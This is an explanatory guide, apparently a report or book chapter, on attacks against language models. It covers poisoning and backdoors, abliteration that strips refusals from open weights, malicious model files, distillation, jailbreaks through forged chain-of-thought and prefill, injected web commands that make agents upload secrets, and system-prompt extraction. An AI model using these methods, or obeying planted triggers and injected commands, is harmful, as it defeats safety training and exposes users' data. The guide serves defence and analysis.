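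The largest model produced the planted command for 92.7% of the test requests, and the smallest for 13.1%. A request counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. That measure is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but it gives a higher rate than counting single attempts would. With an artificial trigger, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command.

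The 92.7% rate came from documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine repair. The rate was 3.2% when the poison consisted of sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. A developer who filters out only suspicious chat transcripts would therefore miss the more effective poisoned documents.

This attack needed far more than 250 documents, since 0.1% of the corpus was half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the artificial trigger, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of requests. The number of documents an attacker needs probably depends on the behaviour they want to train into the model, even if it hardly depends on the size of the corpus.

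It isn't clear why Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training when other planted behaviour faded. The German backdoor faded under training that directly contradicted it, while the agents' later training presumably never involved the trigger. But that difference doesn't explain why the preference for Boeing also faded, since the chat training probably had little to do with aircraft. It's also unclear why larger models kept more of the backdoor in one study and less of the preference in the other.

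### Medical misinformation

A false medical belief would be more dangerous than a preference for an aircraft maker. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack on The Pile, a popular public training corpus. They replaced part of the corpus with misinformation about some medical concepts, left other concepts alone as controls, and trained models on the result.

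Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make the models more likely to spread medical errors. The poisoned models still scored as well as clean ones on the public tests that developers commonly use for medical models, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would not have known it was poisoned.

The poisoned share is about six times that in Souly and colleagues' largest model, but the two results are hard to compare because Souly's team measured whether a trigger reliably produced gibberish, while the other team measured whether harmful answers became more common.

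The Pile also gets most of its medical material from PubMed, an archive of medical research that outsiders can't easily edit. Alber and colleagues found that terms for conditions such as depression and stroke were the most frequent in the corpus, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. An attacker on the open web would probably have more success targeting an obscure drug, because the corpus contains fewer accurate passages about it.

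As a defence, the team checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content but did not change the poisoned weights.

### The Pravda dispute

The best-known claim that someone has poisoned training data in practice concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Another 48.2% of the answers identified the material as disinformation, and 18.2% were inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network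 floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*.

Sadeghi and Blachez barely distinguish between retrieved data, search results and web crawlers, so a reader can't tell whether they mean training or live search. Others removed the ambiguity without new evidence. For example, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that Pravda's content enters the training data of major chatbots.

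Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025 they put 13 questions to each of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers call such a gap in coverage a data void, where live search finds the propaganda because there is little else to find.

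They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting claims as repeated even when the chatbot had flagged them as false. The Decoder lists a separate category for answers that identified the disinformation, so the two sides may disagree about how to classify individual answers. The questions also differed, as only five of the 13 came from NewsGuard.

The data-void explanation fits the citations well, but it doesn't explain most of the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Copilot produced nearly all the citations, while Gemini produced about two-thirds of the false answers. The other 17 false answers could have come from training data, other websites or plain error, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out error.

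Asking the same questions with search switched off would give better evidence. If the false answers disappeared, the chatbot had probably found them online. If they remained, a tester could try an earlier model, trained before the claims first appeared. Dates can settle some cases without a test, because a model can't have learned a claim first published after its training data was collected. A developer could also search its training data for pages from the network. Even a match wouldn't prove that Pravda was responsible, since the network copies from Russian state media and the model may have learned the claim from the original.

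### Signs, checks and repair

Poisoned training data leaves a fault in the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries it. At the shop, the false answer would return in new sessions and for new customers, even with retrieval and memory off. If the poison was in the supplier's retail conversations, other shops using the supplier's model could get the same answer. If it was in the pretraining data, unrelated products built on the same base model could give that answer too. Asking other users of the model whether they see the same fault can therefore help identify which training stage was poisoned.

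A backdoor is harder to recognise because only a few customers will type the trigger. It can look like a random error, or like a prompt injection, which is also set off by a particular piece of text. To tell a backdoor from an injection, the shop can send the suspect text to an unrelated model. An injection contains an instruction that other models may also follow, but a backdoor trigger such as a made-up word or a colour code should have no special effect on a model without the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on clean data never produced the planted command, even with the trigger present.

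Ordinary quality tests do little to reveal poisoning, as the medical study showed, but the shop can ask where the training data came from and who could add to it. Natanzi and Tang recommend recording where data came from, signing datasets and scanning them for poison. Scans have to be nearly perfect if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, and Hu and colleagues warn that filters have little to detect when the poison is written in plain prose.

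Deleting the planted documents protects only models trained afterward, because an engineer can't remove a single statement from the existing weights. If the poisoned examples were in the retail conversations, the supplier can return to the original open-weight model and repeat the fine-tuning without them. If they were in the pretraining data, the original developer has to train the model again at great expense, or the shop has to choose another model.

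More training on clean data might be cheaper than replacing the model. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor added by fine-tuning. But someone who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the extra training has worked. Until the shop has a new model, it can limit the damage by checking actions such as refunds before they happen, as Hu and colleagues recommend for agents.

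## When the model itself was altered or copied

Poisoned training data changes a model through the developer's own training run. Someone can also change a finished model directly, or copy it. Reports often run together four events that need different access and leave different traces:

| What happened | Access the attacker needs | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removed a model's safety training | A downloaded copy of the weights | The altered copy answers plainly worded harmful requests that the original refuses |
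| Someone passed off a tampered or different model under a trusted name | The publisher's account, a look-alike or abandoned name, or write access to the server | The files don't match the publisher's originals |
| A model file ran hostile code | Any way to get the victim to load the file | New programs or network connections start as the model loads, while its answers may stay normal |
| Someone stole or imitated a model | The weight files, or enough accounts to ask a great many questions | Unusual downloads or usage on the owner's side, while the original model works as before |

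None of these requires anyone to deceive a model with words, although some of the copying campaigns did that as well.

### Removing safety training from downloaded weights

Because a model's tendency to refuse is in its weights, anyone who has the weights can train it away. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a few harmful examples can be enough. The shop's supplier might also have weakened the refusals by accident, by training the model on its retail conversations, in which case there was no attacker.

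Editing the weights can work without any such training. The usual technique, abliteration, takes a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor, according to Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* The editor runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and averages its internal activity for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *r*, in which the activity tends to move when the model refuses. With *r* scaled to length 1, the editor replaces each weight matrix *W* that adds to this activity with

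*W′ = W − r rᵀ W*

The new matrix can't push the activity in the direction *r*. In many chat models this suppresses refusals and leaves most other behaviour intact.

Hossain and colleagues tested how well 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters withstand nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. An automatic grader rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack.

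The 74% figure is a score for the quality of harmful answers, not the share of attempts that succeeded. It comes from the best attack the team found for each model. Using the best attack is a reasonable way to measure the risk from open weights, because an attacker with a private copy can also try many settings and keep the best.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that researchers had hardened against misuse or tampering, and they scored above 0.74 too. Developers of such defences often report that a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, but Hossain and colleagues cite a review that put the best result under outside testing at several hundred. A partial explanation in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) is that current defences leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in the model, and abliteration can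 expose it without any fine-tuning.

It isn't clear whether newer models are harder to strip of their refusals. Young compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of models, using 972 harmful prompts. After the direction-based edits, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. With a different method, which adjusts the weights until harmful prompts produce internal outputs like those for harmless ones, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. Only one of the increases clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

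A model that no longer refuses may still be of little use to a criminal. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. A claim about such a model should therefore cover its capabilities as well as its compliance.

### "Researchers removed the model's safeguards"

This sentence means little for a hosted product, where a company runs the model on its own servers and customers only send it text, because an outsider can't edit the model's weights. If the researchers got forbidden answers through clever wording, they used a jailbreak, which leaves the weights unchanged. If they edited a downloaded copy of the model, the company's copy still has its safety training, and the company's filters still work.

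Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. A customer could remove safeguards from a private version, but other customers would still get the original. The company can screen the training examples and shut down the altered version, but Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can design harmful training data to get past this screening.

For an open-weight model, the same sentence describes a serious and lasting problem. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat the work, publish the result and run it without filters or logs. The developer can't enforce later defences on copies that other people control. The risk is mostly to people who could be harmed by what someone does with the stripped model's help, and they may never have used an AI product.

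The kitchenware shop hosts an open-weight model, so both answers apply to it. If a stranger strips the safeguards from a copy at home and gets burglary advice from it, the shop's assistant is as safe as before. To affect the shop's customers, he would have to get his copy onto the shop's server. But he can still use the advice or publish the stripped model.

A tester can usually tell a stripped model from a jailbroken one by asking a harmful question in plain words, in a new session with no system prompt. A stripped model will often answer, while the original model will usually refuse. Many stripped models are also labelled as such on Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading models.

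### A different model under a trusted name

The victim of a substitution believes they have the original model, unlike someone who downloads a stripped model that is labeled as such. Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker can replace a model already in use by compromising the system that delivers updates, the site that stores the model, or the environment in which it runs.

A similar name may be enough to pass off an altered model as the original. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then published it under the real developer's name with one letter missing. On a public test for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

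An attacker can also take over a genuine name that its owner has given up. A model's address on Hugging Face combines the author's name with the model's name. In September 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, showed that after an author deleted an account, someone else could register the name and put a different model at the old address. Unit 42 did this with models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms still offered, and gained access to the environments that ran the replacements. Software that fetched the model by name would have received the replacement, probably without an error.

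Customers of a hosted service have no model files to compare, so they can't check for themselves which model is answering. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presenting the replies as output from its own Kimi model. If so, someone who tested "Kimi" during that period may have tested Claude, even though nobody had altered either model.

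At the shop, a substituted model might recommend a rival's kettles even with retrieval and memory off. If the publisher's copy doesn't do this in the same context, and the shop's installed files differ from the publisher's, somebody probably changed the files after publication.

### A model file that runs hostile code

Some model files can run a program on the computer that opens them. A common older format uses pickle, a Python method for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions can call functions, so an attacker can add a call that starts a program or connects to a server. The code runs while the file is loading, before anyone has asked the model a question.

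This is ordinary malware. The attacker doesn't have to change the model's weights, so the assistant can keep giving correct answers while the attacker copies the shop's customer records. Testing the answers won't reveal the attack. Security staff are more likely to notice an unexpected connection or a new program on the server.

In February 2025 ReversingLabs found two such models on Hugging Face. Code near the start of each file gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. The rest of each file was broken, so loading failed, but only after the hostile code had run. Hugging Face's scanner missed both files, partly because they used an unusual compression format. ReversingLabs thought the files were probably a trial of the method rather than part of an active campaign.

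In April 2025, Hugging Face and the security company Protect AI reported that they had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, about 3.7% of the repositories. The flagged models were not necessarily malicious, because a scanner may flag a function that attackers could misuse even if the model's author had a harmless reason to include it.

The shop can avoid most of this risk by choosing a format such as safetensors, which stores the weights as plain numbers. It also has to refuse any separate loading code that comes with the model, or read that code before running it. Natanzi and Tang recommend loading models in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do less damage.

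### What a matching checksum proves

A checksum is a hash that a supplier publishes so that others can check their copy of a file. If the shop's copy has the same hash, and the supplier used a modern method such as SHA-256, the shop can be practically certain that the two files are identical.

A matching checksum doesn't show that the supplier's file was clean. A model trained on poisoned data has a valid checksum, and so does a pickle file with hostile code in it. If an attacker controls the download page, he can replace both the file and the checksum. The shop should therefore get the checksum from a separate source, or check a digital signature, which shows that someone with the publisher's secret key approved the file. A signature doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the key or the publisher has signed a bad model.

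A mismatch isn't proof of an attack either. Developers often convert weights to a more compact number format to run the model on cheaper hardware, and this changes the checksum. The shop has to find out whether someone legitimately converted the weights or installed a new version. A checksum for the weights also doesn't cover the loading code or the other files in the package, which need their own checks.

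### Searching the weights for a backdoor

If the shop suspects the published model itself, it can look for signs of a backdoor in the weights. This is difficult mainly because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, try to recover it from the model.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that gave them the hidden behaviour, and the scanner relies on this. It gets the model to reproduce memorised text, searches that text for short passages that might be triggers, and measures how each passage affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. The scanner returns a ranked list of possible triggers, which a person can test.

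The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models, and reported few false alarms. The scanner needs the weight files, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder to find, because the code differs each time. The hostile contractor's colour code at the shop might also be harder to find, since the assistant could approve a refund in many different words.

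The scanner also isn't designed to find a falsehood that the model states without a trigger, such as that a kettle is safe to boil dry. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than a matching checksum, though a scan can check for something a checksum can't.

If the scan finds a working trigger, the shop still has to work out who put it there. It can try the trigger on the publisher's original model. If the original responds too, the backdoor was there before publication, and the publisher has to investigate its training data and staff. If only the shop's copy responds, the shop should look at the supplier's fine-tuning and at who had access to the server.

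### Stolen weights and partial extraction

Copying a model doesn't change how the original behaves, so evidence of a theft is in access logs or the leaked files, not in the model's answers. A thief who gets the weight files has the whole model, including its safety training, and can remove that training as anyone with a private copy can. Zhang and colleagues list insiders and badly configured storage among the likely routes for theft. In March 2023, for example, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a file-sharing network, although Meta had given them only to approved researchers.

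Without the files, an outsider can sometimes work out part of a model through its API, the interface through which other software sends it requests. Carlini and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does so by multiplying the list by a fixed matrix:

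*scores = W × internal list*

The vocabulary may have tens of thousands of tokens, but every possible score list lies in a space of only *h* dimensions. The researchers collected more than *h* score lists and found *h* by calculating how many were independent of each other. From the same lists, they could also recover the matrix *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

The team extracted this matrix from two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The matrix is only one layer of a model, so a headline saying the researchers stole ChatGPT would be wrong.

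### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model learns to imitate the old one's answers and can acquire some of its abilities that way, even though no weights are copied. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in violation of Anthropic's terms of service. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the earlier total for all three companies.

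A single request in such a campaign, such as one to analyse some data, can look harmless. Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, spread over hundreds of accounts and aimed at one ability. It says Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly one exchange per account every 100 seconds, around the clock. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists use without idle periods among the US government's warning signs, along with new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately.

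Distillation doesn't require anyone to trick a model, because ordinary answers are useful for training too. But Anthropic says these laboratories often worded their prompts to get around its protections. They wanted Claude's full reasoning, which the company tries to hide because it is valuable for training. Each request from Alibaba's software included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. A laboratory that Anthropic doesn't name sent more than 12,000 test requests with different techniques. Most failed, and the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A careful report would therefore distinguish the false identities behind the accounts, which deceived the company, from the prompts that manipulated the model.

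The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI support the general accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they name six companies that they say have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to Congress in February, and Just Security notes that Google has documented attempts against its Gemini models.

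The evidence is stronger for the copying than for its effect on the rival models. Anthropic can count requests in its own logs, but outsiders can't check those logs or see how much the answers improved another company's model. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. At least one detail in the agencies' advisory is puzzling. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

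In February, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations. By September, the Chinese government was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions.

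The word "theft" is contentious. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the US developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. "Trained on Claude's answers in breach of its terms" describes the allegation more exactly than "stole Claude".

When a model is distilled from Claude, the safety problem is in the new model. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to it, so the new model's developer has to add its own. Claude's own weights don't change, and Anthropic's other customers shouldn't notice anything.

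A possible exception arises when a provider wrongly suspects a legitimate business of distillation. Help Net Security reports that the US agencies suggest providers alter their answers to suspected distillers, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. The business could then see its assistant suddenly get worse and conclude that someone had tampered with the model.

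## When the user talked the model out of its rules

A customer can get a bad answer from the kitchenware shop's assistant by typing, without changing its training data or weights. He may have any of several goals.

A user who asks how to break into a neighbour's house and gets an answer has jailbroken the model, because its safety training was meant to prevent such answers. The neighbour is the person at risk. Jailbreaking an agent that can run commands can also help the user break into other organisations' computers.

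If a user gets the shop's assistant to write his history essay or promise a refund on day 60, he has only got past the shop's own instructions, because safety training doesn't forbid essays or late refunds. The shop loses a little computing power on the essay and possibly £38 on the refund.

He might also get the assistant to reveal its system prompt. Whether this harms the shop or its other customers depends on what the developer wrote in the prompt.

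Reporters may call any of these a jailbreak. A tester can tell the first two apart by sending the same request to the model without the shop's system prompt. If the model writes the essay straight away, the customer got around the shop's rule, not the model's safety training.

People sometimes disagree about whether there was a rule to break. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic understood that the government believed someone had jailbroken Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the White House's report, said that testers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws (Willison, 2026). The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The testers then turned the results into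 scripts through several manual steps.

Moussouris considered this "the model working as intended", since programmers need a model that repairs flaws. Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak. If Anthropic wanted Fable 5 never to look for security flaws, the second request got around that rule, but if it only wanted to prevent attacks, the refusal was arguably the mistake.

### Why wording can defeat a refusal

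Safety training makes a model likely to refuse the kinds of requests in its training examples. It doesn't add separate code that checks each request and blocks the bad ones. The model may therefore be unlikely to refuse a request that differs enough from those examples, even if a person would immediately see that the user is asking for the same thing.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by two weaknesses that earlier researchers identified. Some attackers put the request into a form the safety training didn't cover well, such as a translation exercise or a block of code. Others exploit a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse, for example by claiming authority, or by starting with a small harmless favour and slowly asking for more.

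The model also has to infer who wrote each part of its context, and role labels are only one clue. As Ye and colleagues showed with their probe, the style of a passage can outweigh its label. They also found that the further a token was from the start of the context, the less the model's internal activity marked it as system text, and adding system labels made no difference. This may explain why system prompts lose influence as they get longer. If the shop's developer adds the thirty-day rule at the end of a very long prompt, a customer may find it easier to talk the model out of it.

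### Forged reasoning

Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, and are trained to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested whether a user could exploit this with fake reasoning. They took a harmful request, had another model write reasoning in the target model's style that concluded the request was allowed, and added that reasoning to the request. They call this CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning.

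The team tested six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from a public test set, sending each attack in a single message without revising it. The plain requests, and the standard jailbreaks for which OpenAI had published results, succeeded at most 4% of the time. Attacks with forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time on three versions of GPT-5. The average was about 60%.

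The forged argument worked almost as often with an absurd reason (60% of the time) as with a plausible one (63%). In some of the absurd versions, the reason for explaining how to make cocaine was that the user was wearing a green shirt.

The style mattered far more. When the researchers had a model rephrase each forgery to keep the argument but remove the target's characteristic words and sentence patterns, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They also report online that changing only "The user" to "The request" lowered the success rate by 19%.

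The probe readings fit this explanation. On average, the probe gave the forged passages a 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. After the rephrasing, the average for the forgeries was 29%. When the researchers grouped 626 attempts by this probability, the attack worked 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Half of the attempts were the rephrased versions, so this result partly repeats the earlier comparison and is weaker evidence than it looks.

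In a further demonstration, the attack came from a web page instead of the user. The researchers gave an agent access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise the page, which contained a hidden command to upload the file. The command alone worked in 0–2% of attempts on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

They then dropped the forged reasoning and wrote 212 versions of the text around a fixed upload command. Some versions included a statement that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% when it gave the highest. The pattern also held among the versions with that statement, so it wasn't just a difference between versions with and without it.

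The probe needs access to a model's internal activity, so the team could use it only on open models. They used it on four, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and inferred the explanation for GPT-5 from its behavior. Ye and colleagues also limit their theory to jailbreaks in which the user imitates a more trusted source, which leaves out many others.

The researchers developed this attack in late 2025 and say the leading closed models now mostly resist it. But they think those models have learned to treat reasoning that doesn't sound like their own as suspect, and still can't reliably identify who wrote a piece of text. An attacker who imitates a model's reasoning more closely might succeed again.

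### One paper, two headlines

In June 2026 this work appeared under headlines about two different failures. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers trick chatbots into sharing how to make cocaine* (2026) presents it as a jailbreak, while Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) presents it as a model obeying untrusted text. Both are fair because the researchers demonstrated both, but a reader who saw only one headline would misidentify the attacker in the other test. The user is the attacker in the cocaine test, whereas in the web page test the user only wanted a summary and someone else stole his secrets.

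Tom's Hardware does describe the web page attack further down in its article. It also reports that jailbreaks rose to "roughly 60% across every model tested", which readers could easily mistake for the rate for each model. It was an average, and the lowest rate was 17%.

### The same model behind different software

An attack that fails against a model in one product may work against the same model in another, because the surrounding software determines what an attacker can put into the context. For example, a feature called prefill lets a developer write the first words of the model's reply. Developers use it for harmless purposes, such as starting a reply in the right data format, but an attacker can use it to start the reply with an agreement to help.

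The model then continues a reply that already seems to accept the request. Earlier research found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal would normally begin. Here, the model starts writing only after those tokens.

Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, reported in 2026 on a test of this attack against 11 models, with 420 attempts on each. The published results cover ten of them. Three open models on Trend Micro's own servers accepted the planted words, and the attack worked in 0.7% to 3.3% of attempts. The others ran on cloud platforms:

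| Model | Platform | Did the interface accept the planted words? | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 0.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Google Vertex AI | No | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AWS Bedrock | No | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWS Bedrock | No | 0% |

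The zeros don't measure how well those three models resist the attack, because the interface returned an error before the model received anything. Do cites an experiment by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis in which one of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, had no such check in front of it and complied in 77% of attempts that used the most effective opening words. The two tests used different requests, so the exact gap means little, but it would be wrong to read the 0% as a property of Llama.

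GPT-4o may be another example. Azure accepted the planted words, while OpenAI's own interface reportedly rejects them. Trend Micro bases the claim about OpenAI's interface on a forum post in which an engineer said OpenAI had no plans to allow prefill because it gets around some of the safety training.

Anthropic's products have differed in the same way. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, quoted by Willison, Anthropic acknowledges that this attack sometimes worked through the developer interface but was impossible in the Claude.ai chat app. Anthropic removed the feature starting with its 4.6 models. A claim that the attack worked on "Claude" should therefore specify the version and the interface.

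Trend Micro's success rates, such as the 15.7% for Gemini, don't measure how often an attempt gave an attacker something dangerous. Trend Micro counted both malicious code and leaked system prompts as successes. Its published examples of malicious code only make a web page display a message, a standard way to demonstrate a security flaw.

In August 2026, Willison described a case in which a weakness in an old model exposed a newer model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send developers this reasoning in encrypted form, and researchers found that all the models in a company's family used the same encryption key. They could pass a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model in the same family and jailbreak the weaker model into writing it out, without jailbreaking the strong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to use, and it still accepted prefill. The attack stopped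 working after the researchers told the companies.

The shop runs an open-weight model on its own servers, and Do warns that several common programs for this accept planted replies unless an administrator adds a check. A customer could exploit this if his browser sends back the whole conversation each time, because he could edit the assistant's earlier replies before sending them. He can't write the assistant's lines if the page sends only his new message and the shop's software adds the rest. The shop can prevent the attack with a few lines of ordinary code, without retraining the model. Separate filters around the model can also make products behave differently.

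### Rules that an attacker can satisfy

An attacker can sometimes get what he wants by meeting the conditions in the system prompt, without making the model disobey it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) studies this with assistants that decide whether a link in an email is safe to open. The attackers in the study are outsiders who send emails, so no user talks the model out of its rules.

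Litvak tested 11 models, each with 10 sets of instructions, on the same 2,000 invented emails. Half were phishing (messages that try to steal passwords or money). Changing the instructions could greatly change how much phishing a model caught. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions stressed security, and 97% when they stressed efficiency.

Across all 11 models, the averages were 7% and 55%. But with the cautious instructions, the models also blocked 57% of the legitimate emails.

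Most of the 10 sets also changed the wording of the request that accompanied each email, so the system prompt doesn't account for all of this difference. Litvak varied the system prompt and the request separately on two Gemini models. A security-focused system prompt raised the share of phishing emails they caught by 32 and 37 percentage points, while changing the request raised it by only 1 and 11.

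One system prompt instructed the models to rely mainly on whether the sender's address and the link had the same domain, the part of a web address that someone registers. With this rule, they caught 84.6% of ordinary phishing emails. But an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the address and the link. The models caught only 43.1% of 73 such emails. With a minimal prompt that didn't mention domains, they caught 81.2% of the same emails.

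Litvak ran an automated keyword search on the 281 longer explanations that models gave for letting these emails through, and found that 98% cited the matching domains. The models had followed a bad instruction. Some explanations mentioned a suspicious link but dismissed it because the domains matched.

The study is limited because it is one researcher's preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, and because a language model wrote the emails. Almost all the legitimate emails had matching domains, which made the rule look better than it would in a real inbox. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails with links to other sites, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them.

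The kitchenware shop could make a similar mistake if its system prompt said to approve a refund whenever a customer describes specific damage. A dishonest customer would then only have to mention a cracked lid to get one. The shop's staff would find no trickery in his messages beyond an ordinary lie, and a better-trained model might follow the rule even more faithfully.

### Has someone really extracted the system prompt?

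One reason to want the system prompt is that a customer who knows the rule can satisfy it on the first attempt. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that tries to extract the prompt. The agent chooses among 28 strategies, some of which take several messages, and learns which ones work on each model. They report that it succeeded with all 41 commercial models they tested, given 20 attempts at each.

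Most of the extracted prompts couldn't be checked against the real ones, however. An extraction counted as successful if repeated attempts, and attempts with different strategies, produced similar text, but a model can repeat the same wrong answer. About 27% of the models named the wrong company as their developer, so their accounts of their own instructions may be unreliable too. Nearly all the extracted texts also included instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, which a model could produce from general knowledge about AI assistants.

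The researchers did have a real text for one product, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. The instructions they extracted for one of its helper agents closely matched the original, scoring 0.94 for similarity of meaning. This is good evidence that extraction can work. But the original was hardly a secret, because other people had already found it by unpacking the program, which users install on their own computers.

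An extracted prompt can also be partly real. In one of Trend Micro's tests, a model gave its system prompt word for word and then invented a detailed list of internal settings.

A high score can be misleading even when the real text is available for comparison. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. On a common measure of shared wording, a false version that says the agent must refuse to do these things scores 84 out of 100, while a correct version in different words scores 27.

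Li and colleagues also found that extraction gets harder as products become more complex. They tried an existing method on 150 system prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The method worked less well as the prompts became longer and more structured, and it also worked less well when the software showed the user only the final answer. An attack that works on a simple chatbot may therefore recover much less from an agent.

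Telling the model to keep its prompt secret does little to protect it. Zheng and colleagues tested four leading models and found that such an instruction lowered the quality of the extracted text by 6.0%. A longer instruction that described the known kinds of attack lowered it by 18.4%.

### When a revealed prompt matters

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Users can work out many of the rules anyway by trying different requests and watching the replies.

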